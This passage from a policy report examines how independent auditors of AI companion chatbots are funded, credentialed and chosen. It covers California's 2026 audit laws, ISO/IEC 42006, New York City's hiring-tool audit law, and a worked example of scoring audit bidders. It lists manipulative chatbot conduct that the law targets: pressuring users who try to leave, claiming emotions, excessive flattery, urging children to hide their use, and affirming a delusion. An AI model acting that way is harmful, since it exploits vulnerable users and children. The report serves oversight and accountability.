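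Well-known evaluators also depend on others for resources. Adan and colleagues count free credits from an AI company as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them. The METR team at OpenAI could analyse its data quickly only because OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute. Common Sense Media needs much less from the companies it rates, but it can see only what any customer can see.

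Funding for a single project is also poorly suited to auditing products that change every few months. None of the 12 African projects had all three of a permanent team, its own computers and several years of funding. An auditor without these might assess a companion app accurately in March but be unable to repeat the tests after an update in June.

### What the terms still hide

METR published enough about its work at OpenAI for outsiders to judge the terms it worked under, but this is unusual. Companies don't routinely disclose which evaluators they turned away, which tests they refused or how often an outsider advised against a release. They also choose whom to invite and often what to publish, so the published evaluations may look more favourable than the full set.

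A company's public promises don't settle the terms of an outside evaluation. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators in November, it said the programme met its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge Altman had made in September. A regulator offered an outside evaluation as evidence should ask the company for the signed agreement and a list of every outside evaluation of the same product in the past two years, including any that the company stopped or never published.

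## Legal credentials and the make-up of a qualified team

None of the outside evaluators described so far needed a licence, but starting in 2029, California will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. Registration involves no exam, and none of the three laws on AI audits that California adopted in September 2026 requires an auditor to know any psychology.

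### California's three laws

| Law | What it creates | Whom it binds | What it says about auditors' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Child safety audits of companion chatbots, the first due by January 2029 | Companies that let children use such chatbots and have at least $500 million in yearly revenue (from 2032, smaller ones too) | Nothing, now that AB 1405 is law |
| AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors | Anyone who sells or conducts an audit of compliance with state law, from 2029 | The team must have "any specialized expertise necessary" |
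| SB 813 | A state designation for "independent verification organizations" | Nobody, because the scheme is voluntary | Staff need "sufficient technical expertise" |

The legislature rewrote all three bills before passing them, and some published summaries still describe provisions that it dropped.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. The bill's authors blame his death on coaching by ChatGPT, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Sen. Steve Padilla's office. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4.

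The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, contains an unusually specific list of manipulative behaviours. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of these things with a child:

- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often;
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going;
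- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- using praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context;
- telling the child to hide how much they use it.

A trained reader could check a transcript against most of this list. If the woman leaving for dinner had been 15, the chatbot's reply would have fallen under at least the first two items.

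The item on flattery replaced a more ambitious test. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, defines a reply as "sycophantic" if it validates a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and as "excessively sycophantic" if it is also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. To apply that test, an auditor would have needed company records or product experiments to show the purpose or effect, and a psychologist to show the impairment.

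The California Chamber of Commerce called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the definition was too vague to comply with and might violate the First Amendment. The final wording is easier to apply, but it doesn't cover agreement without praise, such as a chatbot calmly confirming a boy's belief that his classmates are poisoning him.

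The law also defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy or choice, which is close to a definition of manipulation. But it bans dark patterns only in the design of safety features and parental controls, so the ban does not cover the conversation itself.

### What a child safety audit covers

SB 1119 defines a child safety audit as an assessment of a company's "internal controls, processes, and systems". The auditor must describe the company's safeguards and document the tests of whether they work, but the law does not require the auditor to run any. It gives the auditor a right to the necessary documentation but does not mention access to the model, customers' chats or the children. An auditor could probably comply without exchanging a message with the chatbot. Auditors of social media platforms in Europe have similarly often checked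 procedures instead of effects.

The law contains two versions of the section on audits. The stricter one requires "demonstrated competence" and makes the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury, but it would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed. The version that now applies leaves the auditor independence and competence requirements to AB 1405 and omits the perjury clause, although the official summary at the top of the law still mentions it.

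This leaves a gap in 2028, because AB 1405's rules on conduct bind only registered auditors and nobody has to register before 2029. On a plain reading, a company that orders its first audit in 2028 could hire an unregistered auditor, as long as the auditor is an "independent" third party, and neither law would require that auditor to be competent. An attorney general who receives the summary of such an audit should ask who conducted it.

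An earlier version of California's *SB 1119* would have required the Attorney General to write rules for auditors, including eligibility requirements and professional standards. The final law drops this duty and requires the Attorney General only to set up a channel for public complaints by 2028.

Outsiders will learn little from these audits. The auditor gives the report to the company, which sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The Attorney General can demand the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential except when using it for enforcement, and the company may redact trade secrets and private information. The June version would have let researchers see reports under confidentiality agreements and required an annual public report on the audits. Without either provision, nobody outside the state government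 will be able to compare auditors' work.

### The register of auditors

To join the register, an auditor must give the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words and a copy of its standard procedure. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A bidder that advertises as a "registered AI auditor" has therefore shown only that it submitted the required information and paid a fee.

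The rules of conduct are more useful. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or any company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They may not staff an audit with anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject as an employee of the company. They must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish staff who report misconduct. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so it lacks the cooling-off period that specialists in AI auditing recommend.

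Each report must state its limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. This could greatly help a regulator. If an auditor with no psychologist on its team examines a chatbot for emotional harm, it should state in the report that nobody qualified assessed the harm.

A regulator could also argue that "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter" means a psychologist when the subject is severe emotional harm to a child. The agency can adopt further standards of competence, which could explicitly require a psychologist. But the law treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting all of these requirements, apparently including any that the agency adds. Those standards require competence, so an accountant who judged emotional harm without expert help might break them. The state's accountancy board, rather than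 the agency, would investigate any complaint.

### The voluntary scheme

Under SB 813, the same agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Companies may pay these organisations at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system had been audited under an approved standard is relevant but does not decide the case.

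Designation should mean more than registration because the agency must consider an applicant's methods, staff and independence, and can withdraw the designation. But the law requires only technical expertise. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the groups don't have to include a psychologist or clinician.

### The arguments over the laws

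Supporters argue that the state must decide who is fit to audit AI before it can rely on audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), said there were "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced systems. The investment and grant-making group Omidyar Network (2026) backed AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary measures. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

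TechNet, a trade association, objected that mandatory audits are expensive, expose confidential information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. It also warned that companies could face conflicting schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own. The Chamber of Commerce said audits under European law are expensive and lead to a continuous loop of auditing.

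In a joint letter against AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to hold certificates, owe a duty of confidentiality and answer to an authority that could punish misconduct. They fairly described what the field lacks, and the final AB 1405 supplies some of it. But these gaps are a weaker argument against requiring audits at all, because few people will train for a profession that has no clients.

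The California Society of Certified Public Accountants argued that auditing AI already falls within accountants' work and asked for an exemption from any new rules in SB 1119. AB 1405 gave accountants much of what they wanted. Supervision by an existing board is an advantage, but the exemption gives the easiest route into AI auditing to accountants, the profession that knows least about manipulation.

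### ISO/IEC 42006 and private certificates

A bidder may also mention international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Certification bodies audit companies against it and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors and the time they spend on each audit. It adds to an older, general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

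Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is good evidence that a firm can audit how a company manages AI. The certificate that the firm issues covers the company's management system, not its product, so the maker of a companion app could hold one even if the app sends lonely users guilt-tripping messages.

Individuals can earn certificates by passing private exams. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced an Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an audit qualification. It covers AI governance and risk, how AI systems operate, and audit techniques. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers an AI governance certificate that focuses on laws and company policies. Either would be useful to the person who runs the audit or traces its evidence. Neither exam requires candidates to find manipulation in a conversation or to design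 an experiment on people.

### New York City's warning

New York City already has an audit law that defines an auditor only loosely. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio.

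City rules require an independent auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and not to have helped build, sell or use the tool. They don't require any training, licence or experience. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people who worked under the law and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and software companies.

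For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to job applicants. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing was breaking the law.

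The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, and operators misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its complaints line.

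Bias in hiring is much easier to audit than manipulation, since New York City prescribes the calculation and anyone with the data can repeat it. An audit of manipulation depends far more on the auditor's judgement. California's independence rules are stronger than New York City's, but its rules on auditors' competence are nearly as open.

### An illustrative appointment

Suppose an attorney general settles a case with the maker of a companion chatbot for adults. Under the settlement, the company pays for an audit, but the attorney general chooses the auditor. The auditor has to find out how often the chatbot pressures users who try to leave, whether the pressure changes what they do, and whether users become more isolated over eight weeks.

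Three organisations apply. An accountancy firm has audited social media platforms in Europe, and its tax department advises the company. A security laboratory red-teams AI models and once tested an unrelated product for the company. A university clinic treats people who have become dependent on chatbots and has run trials, and one of its psychiatrists gives the company occasional unpaid advice.

The attorney general's staff score each bidder from 0 to 3. A 0 means no relevant experience, a 1 means some knowledge but no comparable work, a 2 means comparable work elsewhere, and a 3 means comparable work on chatbots or, for the last two skills, a long record of comparable work. For independence, a 3 means no ties and a 0 means ties that nothing could remedy.

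| Requirement | Accountancy firm | Security laboratory | University clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged conversations | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Checking the model judge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Experiments with people | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sampling chat records | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Following users over weeks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Handling confidential records and access | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tracing evidence and signing a conclusion | 3 | 1 | 1 |
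| Independence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 13 |

Hiring the clinic alone would be a mistake, even though it has the highest total. It has never staged conversations with a chatbot or drawn a sample from a company's logs, and its skill in following patients can't make up for that. The staff should therefore ignore the totals and require at least a 2 in every row. By that standard, the clinic fails four rows and each of the others fails five.

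Together, the three bidders score at least 2 for every skill. For independence, the team takes the lowest score among those who influence the conclusion, which is 1, because an independent laboratory doesn't remove the accountancy firm's interest in keeping a tax client. Either the accountancy firm would have to give up the tax work before the audit and agree not to resume it for a period afterwards, or the attorney general would have to find another firm. The psychiatrist who advises the company should stay off the team.

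The team would be weak in experiments, chat records and checking the judge, where no member scores above 2. All three areas depend on statistics, so the attorney general should add a statistician from outside the three organisations.

### Who does what, and who signs

| Member | Comes from | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable lead | Accountancy firm | The overall conclusion and its limitations |
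| Experimental psychologist | University | The definitions of manipulative tactics and the results of the experiment |
| Clinician | University clinic | The findings on users' health and isolation |
| Model tester | Security laboratory | A statement that the tests used the version customers get, with a record of every attempt |
| Statistician | Outside the three bidders | The sampling plan before the tests, and every published rate with its margin of error |
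| Data protection specialist | Accountancy firm | The map of the data and any gaps in the records |

The team's lead needs experience of drawing conclusions that others rely on, and should hold a professional licence that can be revoked. An accountant is the obvious candidate, but a psychologist or epidemiologist who has led large trials for drug regulators could also do it. If an accountant leads, the contract should bar them from stating whether the chatbot manipulates people unless the team's psychologist agrees in writing or publishes a dissent. Otherwise the only person accountable for that conclusion would be someone unqualified to draw it.

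The ethics committee is separate from the audit team. It approves the experiment and the eight-week study, can stop either, and does not sign any statement about the chatbot. Its members should not include anyone from the clinic, which would gain from the work going ahead. The eight-week study also needs its own safety monitoring board. The attorney general's lawyers, not the auditors, should decide whether the findings amount to a breach of the law.

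A rough budget helps to expose bids that leave work out. Participants in the experiment would cost about $33,000, as calculated earlier. The eight-week study would need about 3,120 recruits to allow for dropouts, which would cost $187,000 at $60 each. Thirty months of specialists' time at $20,000 a month adds $600,000, for a total of about $820,000 before computing costs. These prices are assumptions, but a bid of $150,000 could hardly cover the whole audit.

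### Recording disagreement

The specialists will disagree, and the contract should specify beforehand how they record their disagreements. Suppose the settlement allows the chatbot to pressure users in no more than 5% of farewells. The team stages 1,000 farewells, and the model tester counts pressure in 60 of them, or 6%, so the chatbot fails. The psychologist accepts only 35 of the 60, which lowers the rate to 3.5%, so by her count the chatbot passes. She considers the other 25, which are remarks such as "I enjoyed this, talk soon", to be ordinary politeness.

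The lead should publish both figures, the rule behind each and examples of the disputed replies, and then say which rule fits the settlement's wording. The lead should not average the figures to 4.75%, because no definition of pressure produces that number. The statistician would add that the margin of error on the 6% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate might be just below the limit even under the tester's definition. Staging more farewells would narrow the margin but would not settle whether "talk soon" is pressure.

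Each member should label replies and write their findings before seeing the others' work. The lead then logs every later change and the reason for it. If a member disagrees with the final conclusion, the report should include the dissent in that member's own words, and the company should not be able to remove it.

### Which findings should rule out a bidder

Some problems are serious enough that no other strength can make up for them:

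- The fee or a future contract depends on the result.
- Someone on the team built the chatbot's safeguards, wrote model replies for it or chose what it was rewarded for in training.
- The bidder would let the company remove a finding or delay the report indefinitely.
- The bidder concealed a past client, an unfavourable earlier audit or an ethics committee's refusal.
- The named experts have not agreed to do the work, or plan to put only a few hours into it.
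- The bidder promises to certify that the chatbot is free of manipulation, which no test could establish.
- In a trial with two chatbots, one of which manipulates users, the bidder can't tell which one it is.

The attorney general can let a bidder fix lesser problems. A laboratory that plans to use a judge model from the same family as the chatbot can switch to another and add human raters. A clinic without secure computers can use the accountancy firm's. Lack of a private certificate shouldn't rule anyone out, nor should published criticism of the company, if the critic's methods were sound and the critic will accept a favourable result.

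### How many such people exist

Nobody counts the people who can audit AI systems for manipulation, and California's register won't provide a count because it doesn't test for the skill. Demand is easier to estimate. The California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide. If 100 apps each needed an audit every two years, there would be 50 audits a year. If each audit needed six specialists, and each specialist could work on three audits a year, 100 specialists could do the work.

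That is a small number for a country with tens of thousands of psychologists, and until 2032 California will need far fewer. Its child safety audits cover only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and few companion apps earn that much. If ten companies qualify, they will need about five regular audits a year, which ten specialists could do, plus extra audits before any major change that increases the risk to children.

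Qualified team members are hard to find because each needs an unusual combination of experience. Many experimental psychologists can design a trial, but few have run one on a chatbot, and some of those work for Google DeepMind or another AI company. Clinicians who helped to shape ChatGPT's replies can't audit them, and model testers often depend on AI companies for access or fees. Testers will also be in demand for audits of catastrophic risks. In May 2026, for example, Illinois's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits of the largest AI developers.

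Fees could also keep small organisations out. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs from auditors. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accountancy firm could afford but a university clinic probably could not. The agency could charge less, or scale the fee to an auditor's income.

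A regulator can increase the supply of qualified auditors by pairing a trainee with each specialist and publishing the rating forms and scenarios once they are no longer in use. It can also hire people for their speciality and teach them the rest. A statistician who has sampled medical records can learn how a chatbot's logs work in a few weeks, while an engineer would need years to learn what a clinician knows. California's agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations, and it could invite psychologists and clinicians into the working groups without waiting for another law.
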